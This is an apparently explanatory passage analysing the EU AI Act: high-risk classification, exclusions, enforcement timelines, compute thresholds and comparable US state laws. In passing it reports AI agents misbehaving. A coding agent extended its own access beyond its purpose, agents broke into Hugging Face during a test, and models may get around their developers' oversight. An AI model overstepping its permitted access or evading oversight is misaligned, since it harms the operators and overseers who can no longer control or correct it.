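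The draft examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* show how hard it is to apply this to advice, because the same program could fit two examples that are classified differently. A system that detects anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdowns is high-risk, while one that detects anomalies for a human operator to check is not, because it only "enriches" the operator's decisions.

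Another example is a system that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes. The Commission accepts that a bad forecast could mislead people inside and outside the company, make the grid less stable and interrupt the supply. It still classes the system as not high-risk, on the grounds that it has no direct link to the harm. This seems too lenient, because people act on such forecasts, as they do on SMART's. There is a practical case for drawing a line somewhere, since otherwise even a weather app used by an engineer might need a risk assessment, but the number of people between a forecast and a blackout is a poor guide to where to draw it.

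### The exclusions for weapons and aircraft

The Act largely excludes weapons and aircraft, two of the standard examples of dangerous connections. Article 2(3), which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reproduces, exempts AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Even if the analyst who wrote the false report about the Chinese ship had worked for a European army, the Act would not have applied to that use.

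artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* bases this exclusion on the EU treaty, which leaves national security to the member states, and on the place of public international law in defence. The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion, so a developer that sells one model to both an army and the public should still have its Article 55 duties for the public model. The boundary may be hard to find in practice, because the exclusion covers national security but not public security, and Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* points out that the two are difficult to tell apart.

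The Act mostly leaves aircraft to aviation safety law. For products under the laws in Section B of Annex I, which include the civil aviation regulation, "only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112" apply in full. The high-risk requirements reach aircraft indirectly. Article 108 requires the Commission to take them into account when it writes aviation rules about AI safety components, as Prighter's *Chapter 13* shows. Annex III also omits air traffic, although it includes road traffic.

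Leaving aircraft to aviation specialists is reasonable, since they already test parts and investigate crashes, and it fits the connection view's emphasis on the setting. But it also means that nobody can judge from the AI Act alone how strictly the EU regulates AI in aircraft. The Omnibus extended this approach to machinery, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

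### The capability rules came into force first

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The high-risk duties for Annex III uses were due to start the same day, but the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the high-risk duties for Annex I products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

For 16 months, therefore, the Commission can fine the developer in the electricity example for neglecting systemic risks, while the supplier has no high-risk duties under the Act. Electricity law and ordinary safety law still apply to the supplier, but within the Act, the capability test currently has much more force than the test of use.

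The Omnibus gives practical reasons for the delay, which was not a decision that capability matters more. The technical standards for providers were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise them. It is easier to start with a few large developers and a single regulator than with thousands of employers, hospitals and utilities in 27 countries.

A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before a cut-off date can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This spares companies from redoing old products, but it also gives them a reason to start selling before the date and avoid significant design changes afterwards.

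One new rule about outputs took effect sooner, on 2 December 2026. It bans systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or sexual images of children. The ban also covers a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Under the Omnibus, developers may still build the underlying technical ability. The ban therefore applies to what providers put on the market and what people do with it, even for sexual images of children, which Narayanan and Kapoor treat as an exception.

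#### Enforcement so far

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can demand documents, test models and restrict access to them. Fines for providers of these models can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. National authorities supervise most other AI systems.

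The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests, sent to companies the Commission has not named, were about safety, security and independent testing. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training content. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself under Article 92.

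On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier answered a question about the incidents with OpenAI's agents by saying that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The published accounts describe requests and warnings, but no fine or recall under these powers.

A few months is a short time for an investigation, so the absence of fines doesn't show that the law is weak. But there are political reasons to be cautious. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that had urged the Commission to act early, told Soares that the first three to six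 months would probably set the tone for years.

### Whether compute measures capability

The most common objection to Article 51 is that training compute is a poor measure of what a model can do. The smaller model in the earlier example used half the computation of the larger one, but with cleaner data or a better design it might be the more capable of the two. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If they halved the amount needed every year, a model as capable as one at the threshold today would need only a quarter as much in two years, and the presumption would no longer apply to it. The measure also excludes compute used after training, although many models do better when they have longer to work on a problem.

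Compute also doesn't measure propensity. GPT-4-Base was far more likely than GPT-4 to use nuclear weapons in the 2024 simulations, although the two presumably had nearly the same training compute, since the later training that GPT-4 received usually takes far less compute than the initial training.

Defenders of the threshold can reply that it is only used to decide whom to examine first. A developer can estimate the compute before there is a model to test, and can't lower the figure by choosing easier benchmarks. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that it lacks the relevant capabilities, and the Commission can designate a model that is below the threshold. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to change the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary.

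This is a good defence of compute as a way of selecting models for testing. It would be a bad way to decide how dangerous a particular model is, but Article 55 leaves that to evaluations. Selecting by compute can miss a small, cheap model that turns out to be unusually good at something dangerous, such as hacking. The Commission has to notice such a model before it can designate it, and if the developer has already published the weights, designation won't remove them from circulation.

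### General agents and lists of uses

Annex III lists uses in advance, but the owner of a general agent may decide what to use it for from one day to the next. The same agent could sort invoices in the morning and job applications in the afternoon, and only the second use is on the list.

The Commission's draft guidelines are meant to close this gap. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system counts as high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. If the provider does consistently exclude them and a buyer uses the system for recruitment anyway, the buyer takes over the provider's duties, as the electricity supplier did. The Commission also reviews Annex III every year and can add to it.

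These answers work fairly well when a person chooses the new use. They may still place heavy duties on a small employer that does not realise it has become a provider. The guidelines are also neither final nor binding. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* projects a final version by the end of 2026.

They work much less well when the agent extends its own access, as PocketOS's coding agent did without anyone deciding to change its purpose. If a similar agent found a way into a grid operator's controls, Article 25 would not obviously make anyone responsible as a new provider, because nobody had changed the system's purpose. The Act would deal with the danger mainly through the developer's duty under Article 55 to reduce the risks of cyberattack and loss of control, which applies only to models with systemic risk. If somebody deliberately installed a weak model in the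 control room, Article 6 would apply instead of Article 55.

### State laws in the United States

California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced models. Whether these laws apply depends on the developer and the model, so they resemble Article 51 much more than Article 6. An electricity supplier would not become subject to them by using a model to run a power grid.

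California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. The model in the electricity example would be far below that threshold. The strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, instead of the 15 days California usually allows.

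California's law is clearer than the EU's about models that a company uses only internally. Soares calls the Hugging Face break-in a real-world example of the kind of risk the AI Act was meant to address, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Most of the agents in that test ran on an internal research model, so the Act may not have covered that model at all. In California, a large developer's plan must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of those risks.
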